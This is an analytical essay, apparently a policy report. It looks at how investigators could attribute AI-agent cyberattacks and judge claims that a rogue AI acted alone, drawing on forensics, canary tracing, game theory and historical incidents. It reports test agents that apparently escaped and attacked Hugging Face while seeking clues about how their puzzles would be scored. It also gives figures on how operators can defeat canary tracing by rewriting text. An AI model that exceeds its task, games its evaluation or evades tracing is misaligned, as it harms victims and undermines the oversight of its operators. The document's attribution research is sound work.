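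Outsiders could not do the same. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators that others could check, and Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said the public still didn't know "how often humans had to intervene", for which Anthropic had published only estimates.

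Sometimes the AI company will have no record to share. *Signals in the Noise* notes that some providers let business customers turn off the logging of prompts and outputs and delete any already stored.

### What the operator's logs can show

Police who seize the computer an agent ran on may learn much more. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines. They gave it tasks and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. OpenClaw's transcripts recorded what the user had asked and when, the commands the agent had run and their results, and as much of the model's reasoning as the AI company had passed on.

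An investigator can use such a transcript to trace an action to its origin. Gruber and Hilgert distinguish actions that the user directly instructed from those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. In the port case, stopping the cranes after a general order to disrupt trade would count as derived from an ambiguous instruction, but it would still be a directed attack. If the agent had escaped from a test, the transcript should show it initiating the attack itself.

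Transcripts can make an AI following orders look as if it acted alone, or the reverse. An agent may act at three in the morning, with no message from anyone, because its user scheduled the task weeks earlier. When an OpenClaw agent passes part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instructions as a user's, although no human wrote them. Investigators can look for tampering by comparing the transcript with the program's running log. A command that appears only in the log suggests that somebody altered the transcript.

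Even a complete transcript leaves gaps, because many AI companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text that the model received before each decision. A model can also act differently on the same input, so investigators cannot settle the matter by running the agent again to see whether it attacks without an order.

### Money, computing power and human contact

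An agent that relies on a model in a company's data centre must contact that company at every step of its reasoning. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary programmers produce the same kind of traffic all day, so only an unusual volume or timing stands out. According to the same expert, an operator who runs a leading model on private hardware needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and buying them may leave records.

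These records can identify an AI's operator, but they provide little evidence of whether the operator ordered the AI to act. A military cyber unit planning an attack and a research institute running a careless test would both have paid for computing power.

They can also point to the wrong operator. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group had stolen an API key, a code that lets a program use an AI model at the account holder's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Tracing the bill would have led investigators to the account holder, who was one of the attackers' victims.

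Messages between an agent and a person are more revealing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found targets and started attacks without further help. The Telegram messages showed who was directing it. Someone who saw only the attacks might have thought the agent was acting alone.

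Finding no messages to the AI proves less than finding some, because one instruction at the start may be enough. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that investigators could still look for communications between leaders or commanders, even if an AI carried out the entire attack. An intercepted conversation might be the only direct evidence of a sponsor's order. Intelligence agencies would probably hold it, and publishing it could reveal how they got it.

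### What targets and beneficiaries suggest

Anthropic could tell from the prompts that somebody had directed the 2025 campaign, but its case against China was more circumstantial. Klein said the servers and methods resembled those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and the targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

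The office hours are evidence of human involvement, as well as of which country the activity came from, because software can also run at night and on weekends. But this evidence is weak on its own, and *Signals in the Noise* gives little weight to the timing of an agent's activity because timing is so easy to imitate.

The choice of targets can help test an operator's explanation. OpenAI could explain why its agents had gone to Hugging Face, where they were looking for clues about how their puzzles would be scored. It would be much harder to think of an innocent task that led an agent to banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

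The experts in *Signals in the Noise* suggested two signs that an AI is acting on its own: it does far more than its task requires, or it uses state-level skills for a trivial goal. The attack on Hugging Face fits both, but the experts made their suggestions before it happened, and nobody had tested them on a confirmed case. Anthropic's 2026 report finds that lone hackers with AI can now run campaigns that once needed teams of specialists. This also weakens the second sign, because a teenager using AI for a prank might show the same mismatch between skill and purpose.

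Investigators may learn more from what happens after an attack. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers in the 2025 campaign had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. An AI that had broken in by accident would have had no other teams to pass its access to.

Conclusions drawn from motive alone are easier to dispute. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American company's closely watched model when they had private ones. She suggested that they had wanted Washington to notice. A sceptic could use the same choice of model to argue that the hackers didn't work for the Chinese state.

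China's embassy in Washington disputed this circumstantial part of the case. Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, which also reported that independent agencies had not yet confirmed Anthropic's finding. The embassy did not blame an AI, which would have been a poor defence because Anthropic had records of people choosing the targets. Denying any link to China was safer, since Anthropic had published little of its evidence for that link.

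### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise wanted a quick way to find out who owned an AI agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes one for agents that use a hosted model, meaning one that runs on a vendor's computers and that customers reach over the internet. The victim can see what the agent is doing in its network, and the vendor knows which account the agent uses, but neither knows both. The proposal connects the two pieces of information with a "canary", a piece of distinctive content that the agent will read and pass on to its model.

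Suppose the agent is still active in the port's network. The police put a file containing a unique reference code on a server that the agent is likely to search, and note when the agent opens it. The agent sends the text to its model, so the code enters the vendor's logs under a particular account. The police then ask vendors to search for the code in log entries made within a few minutes of that time. A vendor that finds it can suspend the account, or identify the customer if the law requires it.

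In the researchers' tests, vendors could recover every reference code that reached the model. But some agents shorten or reformat text before the model sees it, and an operator who wants to hide can have software rewrite it. So the researchers also tried canaries based on meaning instead of exact words, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each of these is common on its own, so the investigators plant a secret combination and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of it.

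The researchers planted five such properties and required three matches for conversations and four for the other two kinds of agent. The table shows how often the vendor found the right session and, in the last column, how often an unrelated session also matched.

| Type of agent | No attempt to hide | Operator rephrases all text | Operator rewrites known properties | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
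| Web-reading | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversational | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting also damages the information the agent needs. In one test with conversations, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. In a test with the hacking agent, it cut the share of puzzles solved from 39% to 17%.

The false matches matter because vendors have so many customers. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active during the search, a rate of 3.6% would produce about 360 false leads. Stricter settings reduced the rate for conversations to 0.2%, or about 20 false leads, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. The researchers intend the search to produce a shortlist for staff to review. Their hacking test was also small, with 15 puzzles and 150 unrelated sessions.

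The method depends on a vendor that keeps logs and answers honestly. A state could stop a vendor it controls from answering, and if an operator ran the model on private computers, investigators would have no vendor to ask. Investigators also need to predict what the agent will read next, which they cannot do once it has left.

A successful trace leads to an account, whether the account holder is malicious or careless. Tracing would help most when someone blames an unknown AI system, because it would show whose agent it was. An operator who blames their own system has already admitted that the agent was theirs, but the vendor could still test the claim that it acted on its own by reading the prompts in the traced session.

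### Whether the three-level framework could be used

Malik and colleagues offer a legal test for each layer of attribution. Technical attribution requires several independent forensic clues that point to a system under a state's control. Operational attribution requires a record of which unit or commander configured and activated the system. Command attribution requires that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use.

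Investigators already do the technical work of tracing cyberattacks, but outsiders rarely learn who ordered them. Malik and colleagues consider the technical evidence strong for Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, but as with NotPetya, no public record shows who authorised it. For Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China, even the technical evidence is weak, because the hackers avoided leaving recognisable tools. Nobody outside China has documented that campaign's chain of command.

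Operational attribution relies on a document that the suspected state writes, stores and can classify. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a state can always make this finding about itself, while outsiders may never be able to. Their test could help a parliament that can demand the document from its own government. It would help the port's government only if the neighbour published the document or somebody leaked it.

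The command test also has a legal problem. In 2004 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" to convict a commander. He had to have information that put him on notice of crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers commanders who should have known, but Malik and colleagues concede that an AI may act too fast to give its commander any warning.

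Moreover, a commander who should have foreseen that an agent would escape could fail the command test even if the state truthfully said that nobody had ordered the attack. The test may help a court to assign blame, but the port's government could not use it to find out whether its neighbour had meant to attack.

The 2025 espionage campaign shows that investigators may be able to answer one of these questions but not another. The prompts leave little doubt that people directed the campaign, but no public record names a Chinese unit or commander, so the operational and command tests would remain unmet. Malik and colleagues do not claim to improve the standards of evidence, and their companion paper, by Nayak and colleagues, also leaves open how sure a government needs to be before it attributes an operation.

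### Where the evidence runs out

Anthropic could discover and stop the 2025 campaign only because the hackers used a proprietary model, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no prompts with a vendor, no usage bill and no account that a canary could identify. According to *Signals in the Noise*, almost no traces are visible from outside. One of its interviewees doubted that models could reason well on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000, but a state can afford better machines.

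The best record of an order would then be on the suspect's own computers. Investigators can use Gruber and Hilgert's comparisons to detect a careless deletion, but only if they have access to the disk. If a foreign ministry hands over only a selection of transcripts, investigators can't tell what it has withheld.

A single genuine order is enough to disprove the claim that nobody gave one, but the claim is much harder to prove. How much investigators learn from finding no order depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that the neighbour ordered the attack on the port. If their access is good enough that they would find an existing order 90% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 9%. If the neighbour controls the records and they would find an existing order only 10% of the time, finding none lowers it only to about 47%.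 The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning explains why OpenAI's transcripts were persuasive and why a ministry's assurance that it has searched its files would not be.

Even with full access, investigators would not be able to expose an operator who released an unreliable agent near a rival's networks and hoped for damage. They would find no order in the vendor's records or the operator's logs, because nobody gave one. Payment records or a canary would identify the operator, who may already have admitted owning the agent. Investigators would also find that nobody contacted the agent during the attack and that it chose the target itself. The operator would benefit from the rival's losses, but that would also be true after a real accident.

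The command test comes closest to covering this case because it depends on what the commander knew. Investigators might find that staff had reported earlier escapes and that nobody had acted on the reports. But OpenAI's staff also let a test continue in June after an alert, and there is no sign that they wanted the agents to attack anyone. An official who hoped for the damage can leave the same warnings, instructions and damage as a careless one, and may never have told anyone about that hope.

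## Why might a victim accept the story?

When investigators can't establish who gave an order, the victim's government still has to tell its public something. A government that knows who gave the order may prefer to keep it quiet. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival states often help to keep each other's military secrets because both fear that a small conflict will grow. Winter-Levy's review of the book, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), opens with the Korean War.

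### Soviet pilots over Korea

During that war the Soviet Union secretly sent pilots to fight American aircraft over North Korea. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that they wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and had orders to speak Korean over the radio. They also had to stay away from territory held by United Nations forces, so that a crash would not expose them. The Americans soon saw through the disguise, because they heard the pilots speaking Russian and knew that China had no trained fighter pilots.

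In late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence agencies wrote of a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and were piloting more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. The US government kept this from the public until officials declassified the documents about half a century later.

Carson argues that announcing that Soviet pilots were attacking American airmen would have led hawkish politicians and voters to demand action against the Soviet Union itself, and a president who refused would have looked weak. While the public didn't know, the president could fight the pilots over Korea without attacking the Soviet Union.

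Each government could also draw conclusions from the other's secrecy. Sending pilots showed that Stalin was serious about Korea, and disguising them showed that he wanted to keep the fight limited. If he had intervened openly, it would have been much harder to believe that he wanted a limited fight.

The two governments never explicitly agreed to any of this, and Carson uses the word "collusion" mostly for tacit cooperation. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. In Carson's version, the rival governments are the actors and their publics are the audience. Both governments can see what happens backstage, and both hide it from the audience because they could not keep the war limited if the public saw it.

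Carson finds the same habit elsewhere. Nazi Germany tracked secret Soviet involvement in the Spanish Civil War and adjusted its own role to avoid stirring up hawks in Britain and France. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019) describes how the United States armed Afghan rebels through Pakistan in the 1980s. Openly acknowledging this aid might have provoked a Soviet attack on Pakistan. In 1985 President Reagan adopted the more ambitious goal of forcing the Soviets out of Afghanistan, but his administration still concealed some of what it was doing.

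These governments could mostly stay silent, but the port's government could not, because everyone would know that the cranes had fallen and that two people were dead. It could hide only the cause, and to do that it would need a public explanation that its neighbour was willing to support. Carson's cases are good evidence that enemies can cooperate in concealment without discussing it, but weaker evidence that they could maintain a false story under questioning. Winter-Levy also notes that the book contains little about cyberspace.

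### Three incidents in the air

On June 20, 2019, Iran announced that it had shot down an American surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while a senior US officer said it had been over international waters (Riechmann, 2019, *Trump suggests Iran’s shootdown of drone was accidental*). President Trump first tweeted that Iran had made "a very big mistake". A few hours later, he said he found it hard to believe the attack was intentional and blamed "a general or somebody", perhaps somebody "loose and stupid" (WHDH, *Trump says Iran made big mistake in downing US drone*).

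Iran never used this excuse. Its commanders presented the attack as a warning. RFE/RL's *Trump Appears To Downplay Drone Strike, Says 'Hard To Believe' Was Intentional* (2019) noted the change from Trump's harsher tone that morning. Trump gave one reason for restraint, saying it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard.

Trump still came close to retaliating openly for something he had just described as a probable mistake. That night he called off a military strike on Iran shortly before it was due to begin, saying that it would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. American news organisations reported that the United States had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead.

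In the second case, the state responsible offered the excuse. On March 9, 2022, an unarmed Indian missile, reportedly a BrahMos cruise missile, landed in Pakistan. It damaged property but killed nobody (Gluck, *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day. On March 11, India admitted the missile was its own and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).

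Pakistan replied with a list of questions, which Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* printed in full. It wanted to know:

- what safeguards India had against accidental launches, and what had gone wrong this time
- what type of missile it was
- what path it had followed, and how it had come to turn into Pakistan
- whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, and if so why that had failed
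- whether India kept its missiles ready for launch even during maintenance
- why India had said nothing until Pakistan announced the incident
- whether the armed forces had really been handling the missile, or "some rogue elements"

Pakistan also demanded a joint investigation. Its national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, questioned whether the launch had been inadvertent or "something more intentional". Yet Pakistan did not fire back, and Gluck found no sign that it had publicly threatened to. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's foreign ministry warned that, with such short distances and response times, a misinterpretation could have "grave consequences".

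India later shifted the blame from the equipment to the people using it. In August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers, and The News International's *BrahMos missile Pakistan again asks India for joint probe* reports that the inquiry had blamed a deviation from standard procedure. Pakistan rejected the "purported closure" of the matter, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan rejects India’s ‘purported closure’ of inquiry into missile accidentally fired* (2022). A year after the launch, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) complained that India had neither agreed to a joint investigation nor shared its findings. Pakistan acted as though the launch was an accident but refused to say that India had proved it.

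The third case involved several excuses. During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of September 9–10, 2025, Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch aircraft shot some of them down. Reuters' *Belarus says it shot down some drones that went astray* (2025) reports that the head of Belarus's general staff blamed electronic jamming by both sides but did not say whose drones had gone astray. Russia's defence ministry said that it had chosen no targets in Poland. *Weaken, divide and deter*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes how Russian state media promoted the theory that Ukraine had launched the drones to draw Poland into the war.

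On September 11 Trump told reporters, "It could have been a mistake." The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that Poland would also have wished for a mistake, but "it wasn't. And we know it." Reuters' *Poland says Russian drone incursions could not have been a mistake* (2025) called his reply a rare contradiction of Trump by a close ally. A week later Trump said he couldn't comment on whether it was a mistake, but "let's hope it was that", according to TVP World's *Russian drones should not have been that close to Poland, says Trump*.

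Trump's and Poland's interests may help explain their disagreement. Trump was trying to end the war in Ukraine and had hosted Putin in Alaska a few weeks earlier. Poland borders Ukraine, Belarus and Russian territory, and wanted more protection from NATO. It was more likely to get that protection after a deliberate attack.

The evidence was also mixed. Daily Sabah's *Poland’s Tusk rejects Trump’s accidental drone strikes claims* reported that, according to Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, 400 drones and 40 missiles had crossed into Ukraine that night. An attack of that size shows Russia's hostility, but it also makes it more plausible that jamming sent a few dozen drones off course. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reported that investigators eventually found more than 30 drones in 27 places. Some contained Polish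 SIM cards, which would help them use Polish phone networks, although such cards can also work abroad. Most carried no explosives, which is consistent with both a test of Polish defences and the decoys Russia uses against Ukraine.

According to the newspaper, the investigators leaned towards a deliberate test, but their reasoning is classified. In October 2026 the newspaper reported that military prosecutors had closed the case because they couldn't identify who had ordered and directed the attack, although they knew where the drones had taken off.

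| Incident | Who suggested it was unintended? | Who accepted this? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone, 2019 | Trump | Nobody in Iran; Trump himself still considered a strike | Trump called off the strike |
| Indian missile, 2022 | India | Pakistan did not, but held back | India dismissed three officers |
| Drones in Poland, 2025 | Belarus, Russia and Trump | Trump, tentatively; Poland refused | NATO strengthened its air defences |

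None of these incidents killed anyone or led to an open military attack in return. The victims might have held back even without the excuses, so these cases can't show whether the excuses restrained them.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides evidence that casualties strongly affect how a state retaliates. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. To test whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to the loss of an American aircraft, randomly assigned to be either crewed or a drone. The games, and a survey experiment with military officers, supported the idea that losing a drone provokes less retaliation. Lin-Greenberg suggests that the loss of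 a drone causes less anger, gives less reason to weaken the enemy's forces, and is easier for a government to disavow.

### The Blame Game

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, use a mathematical model to work out when a victim should tolerate an attack. They focus on whether blaming the attacker would benefit the victim, whereas the model by Baliga and colleagues is about how sure a defender must be of a suspect's guilt.

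Their "Blame Game" has two players, an attacker and a victim. The attacker decides whether to attack, which would bring it a gain *G* and cause the victim a loss *L*. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which can include a counterattack as well as a public accusation.

The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not. It might be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack conclusively or because the victim has no suitable way to respond. The attacker knows which type it is. A knowledgeable victim knows too, while any other victim has to rely on an estimate, *v*, of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. The victim has already suffered *L* whatever it does next, so only these payoffs affect its choice:

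| Victim's choice | If the attacker is vulnerable | If the attacker is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Gains *g* | Loses *c* if knowledgeable, *C* if not |
| Stay silent | Loses *N* if knowledgeable, *n* if not | Loses *N* if knowledgeable, *n* if not |

The harm from staying silent includes public anger at a government that does nothing. Edwards and colleagues assume that this harm is at least as large when the government knows who did it (*N*) as when it doesn't (*n*), because people are less forgiving if it knows. The harm from blame that achieves nothing includes the humiliation of making a threat and not carrying it out. They assume that this harm is at least as large when the government has little evidence (*C*) as when it has more (*c*), because an accusation with little evidence looks worse.

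A victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable should always blame the attacker. If it knows the attacker is invulnerable, it should stay silent when public anger would do it less harm (*N*) than an empty accusation would (*c*).

A victim without this knowledge gains *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* on average by blaming and loses *n* by staying silent. Blaming is the better choice only when *v* is greater than (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

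An attacker that is vulnerable to blame makes a similar calculation. If it expects to be blamed, it should attack only if *G*, the value of the attack, is larger than *l*, the harm that blame would do to it. If it expects a victim without knowledge to stay silent, it has to consider the risk that the victim knows more than it seems to. With *G* at 2 and *l* at 8, for example, the attacker should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the victim is knowledgeable.

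An invulnerable attacker should always attack, so the victim can't deter it with better evidence. Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from improving their own ability to attribute attacks. But they think conflict would be less likely if both sides could identify attackers well, since a country that expects to be an easy victim may attack first.

Edwards and colleagues apply the model to several real cases. When Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. It probably knew who was responsible but had no good response, so an accusation would only have made it look weak. Japan likewise did not directly accuse China of halting rare earth exports to force the release of a detained fishing captain. They suggest that Iran's initial silence about Stuxnet would also have been rational if Iran thought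 it couldn't hurt the attackers.

They see the opposite result in the 2016 election case. Russia was probably invulnerable to blame, and President Obama doubted that shaming it would work. But public pressure made silence more politically damaging, until the US government accused Russia anyway.

Their example from Gaza is the closest to a dispute over a rogue AI. In 2008 the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, which Hamas governed. Israel answered that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from the territory and would not let it "subcontract out terrorism". Israel blamed Hamas because it controlled the territory, so it did not need to establish who had ordered the attack. The port's government could similarly hold its neighbour responsible for any AI agent run by the neighbour's institutions, whether or not anyone had ordered the attack.

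The model fits these cases partly because Edwards and colleagues chose the payoffs after seeing what had happened. They acknowledge that policymakers would find it hard to estimate the payoffs in advance. Syria had also been building the facility in secret, which gave it a reason for silence that the model leaves out. Israel did not officially admit to the attack until 2018, so both sides kept quiet, much as Carson would expect.

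### How an AI story changes the victim's choice

The Blame Game doesn't allow the attacker to offer an excuse, but it can show what an excuse might do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim would gain 4 by blaming a vulnerable attacker, lose 6 by blaming an invulnerable one, and lose 3 by staying silent. It should blame the attacker if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above 30%. If voters accept that an AI may have acted alone, they will be less angry about a mild response. If that reduces the loss from silence from 3 to 1, the threshold rises to 50%. A victim that put the chance at 40% would have blamed the attacker before, but now it stays silent.

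Real AI accidents could also make a mistaken accusation more embarrassing. If that embarrassment raises the loss from useless blame from 6 to 12, the threshold rises again, to about 69%.

A victim that knows who attacked it can benefit too. If it blames an AI of unknown origin, its public will judge it as a government that doesn't know who attacked, and the penalty for its silence falls from *N* to *n*. It could therefore have a reason to look less informed than it is.

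However, an AI's involvement may not make people more lenient. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes two survey experiments with American national security experts. In one, a hypothetical accident involving a rival's forces killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved if the accident involved an AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. A government that blames its AI may therefore do worse than one that blames an officer's mistake.

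The comparison was between two kinds of accident, so a state that attacked deliberately might still prefer that people blame an AI failure. The scenario also involved a weapon and dead soldiers, and the experts might have reacted more calmly to stolen files.

In the other experiment, experts were less willing to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack against it, and many victims will probably do the same. A government that wants to avoid military action could then say it was unwilling to risk war based on an AI's analysis.

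### What makes acceptance likelier

The number of deaths probably matters most in whether a victim accepts the story. Two dockworkers have died in the port case, so acceptance there may be harder than the drone and missile cases suggest. An attack that only copied files would be easier to overlook, and a failed attack, like those in Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026), would be easier still.

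Unclear evidence also makes the story easier for a victim to accept. If voters have heard a recording of a commander ordering a drone strike, their government can't easily tell them that the pilot made a mistake. But the evidence about what an AI agent was ordered to do will often be incomplete or secret, and a cautious government can truthfully say it isn't sure.

An early admission with an apology gives the victim something to show its public. India was slow to admit the missile was its own, and Pakistan made the delay one of its main complaints. Most of Pakistan's questions would apply, with little change, to an escaped AI agent. The port's government would want to know which model it was, how it got from a test network to the port, why nobody could switch it off, and why the neighbour waited to say anything. A ministry that answered these questions without being asked would be easier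 to believe than one that only expressed regret.

Compensation can help repair relations even if the victim never accepts the explanation. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had misidentified the building, apologised, and agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage. China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake, but the payments helped the two governments repair their relations without agreeing on whether it was deliberate.

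A victim's other interests may also affect whether it accepts the story. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's Clément Delangue wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but the company would not take legal action for the time being. The attack had killed nobody, OpenAI had admitted its role, and the two companies still wanted to work together. A government might be similarly patient with a neighbour that buys most of its exports.

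### What acceptance costs

A perpetrator who escapes punishment may attack again. OSW's analysts thought Russia had taken earlier restraint by Poland and other countries as a sign that they feared escalation, and expected further provocations unless the West responded firmly and together. Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki (2025), in *Russia's drone incursions*, also warned that a weak response would embolden Russia.

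*NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that within about ten days of the incursion into Poland, another Russian drone entered Romania and three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace. These incidents suggest that a victim should strengthen its defences whatever it says in public. They don't prove that accepting excuses leads to more attacks, since Poland had rejected the excuse and shot drones down, and Romania had recorded ten similar incidents before this one.

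NATO's response did not depend on Russia's intentions. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" whether or not Russia had meant it, and the alliance announced a new air defence mission on its eastern flank. The port's government could likewise disconnect the cranes from the internet and demand compensation without deciding whether the neighbour was lying.

A government that endorses a false story risks exposure at home. The United States kept its secret about Soviet pilots for decades, but Winter-Levy points out that satellite images, smartphones and private investigators have made covert action much harder to hide. For example, the research group Bellingcat apparently unmasked the Russian agents who travelled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal, and British officials learned of some of its disclosures only shortly before the public did.

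Cyberattacks add potential witnesses. A security company may have its own copy of the port's logs, and the AI vendor may have the prompts and decide to publish what it knows. If the order became public six months later, the port's government would face both the original demand for retaliation and anger about the lie. The dockworkers' families would have particular reason to be angry, because the government had told them that nobody meant to harm the port. Winter-Levy asks how people should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public to avoid a wider war, and thinks Carson could have explored this question further.

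Allies can also suffer if they believe that the cranes failed because of one laboratory's bad test. They may not check their own ports for the same agent, and may keep sharing networks and information with the neighbour. The port's government could tell them the truth privately, but every additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. The government would also struggle to ask for help later against a country it had publicly cleared.

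### When the victim invents the story

Trump's comment about somebody "loose and stupid" shows that a victim can offer the perpetrator an excuse without being asked. He had similarly suggested in 2018 that "rogue killers" might be responsible for Khashoggi's disappearance. He may have believed these explanations, but his remark about Poland, "let's hope it was that", shows that he also wanted one of them to be true.

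Much of the evidence for this behaviour therefore comes from one president, who talks to reporters more freely than most leaders do. Other governments may do the same more quietly, by calling an attack a "technical fault" or not announcing it.

An AI would be convenient to blame in an invented story. The port's government holds the logs from its own network and could accurately report finding an AI agent there. If it left out the traffic from the neighbouring country, reporters might guess that nobody was controlling the agent. The government could do this without the foreign ministry's help.

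However, the perpetrator can undermine the story by taking credit, as Iran did in 2019. A state that stopped the port's cranes to force concessions may want the victim country's public, as well as its officials, to know who was responsible.

### Blaming a rival for a real accident

A victim may also be tempted to do the reverse and blame a hostile state for an attack that an AI made without orders. A government can't sanction a machine, and if it admits that the attack was an accident, it may have to explain why its port was so poorly protected. Accusing an unpopular neighbour would direct public anger abroad and might win support for sanctions the government already wanted. The temptation would be strongest if the AI had escaped from one of the government's own laboratories.

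Edwards and colleagues exclude this case from their model by assuming that a victim never blames a party it knows to be innocent. They do consider honest mistakes. If one country blames another for an accident or a third party's attack, and the blamed country responds by attacking, two countries that had been at peace can end up in conflict.

Something close to this almost happened in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Russia, but Poland and NATO soon said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Zelensky may have been sincere, but Ukraine would have benefited if its allies had believed him. NATO would then have had to decide how to respond to Russia over an attack on a member state that Russia had not carried out. After the 2025 incursion, Russia's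 senior diplomat in Warsaw cited the Ukrainian missile while denying that the drones were Russian.

A false accusation is riskier when somebody else knows the truth. If the US government had blamed China for the attack on Hugging Face on July 17, 2026, OpenAI's admission four days later would have made the accusation look absurd. An accuser is safer if the operator stays silent, either because it hasn't noticed that its agent escaped or because the accuser controls the operator.

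## What do false claims do to the credibility of true ones?

If the port's neighbour really had lost control of its agent, its foreign ministry would say that nobody ordered the attack, but it could say the same just as easily if it had ordered the attack itself. Since the wording can't show which is true, the port's government has to ask how often guilty governments make the same claim.

### How lies dilute a true claim

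Suppose that before anyone makes a statement, the port's government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rogue AI was responsible and an 80% chance that somebody ordered the attack. An innocent operator always says that its AI acted alone. A guilty operator says so with probability *q*, and otherwise stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that the claim is true is

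0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*)

In 100 such attacks, 20 operators would be innocent, and all 20 would make the claim. If *q* is 0.1, eight of the 80 guilty operators also make it, so 20 of the 28 claims are true, or 71%. If *q* is 0.5, 40 guilty operators make the claim, and only 33% of the claims are true. If *q* is 1, every operator makes the claim, and the chance that it is true is 20%, the same as the port's government believed before hearing it.

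The innocent operators behaved identically in all three cases. They lost credibility because of what the guilty ones did.

A guilty operator has little reason to protect the claim's credibility. Suppose the port's government retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure that somebody ordered the attack, and it is 80% sure before the operator says anything. If half of guilty operators make the claim (*q* = 0.5), hearing it lowers the government's confidence to 67%, and it holds back. Other guilty operators will notice that the excuse works and start using it. Once *q* rises above 0.75, the claim no longer lowers the government's confidence enough to prevent retaliation, even when the operator is telling the truth.

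Some guilty operators will still not blame their own AI. A state that nobody would otherwise have traced would expose itself by doing so, and a state that wants credit for an attack won't blame a malfunction. Blaming an unknown AI admits almost nothing, so more guilty suspects will probably do it, and a victim should treat that claim as weaker evidence that an AI acted on its own.

The port's government can't observe *q* and can only guess it from exposed lies. It may also have a different estimate for each country, trusting an ally that has admitted embarrassing accidents before and distrusting a rival that denied an earlier attack. False claims therefore do the most damage to honest operators in countries that the victim already distrusts.

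### How true claims help the next liar

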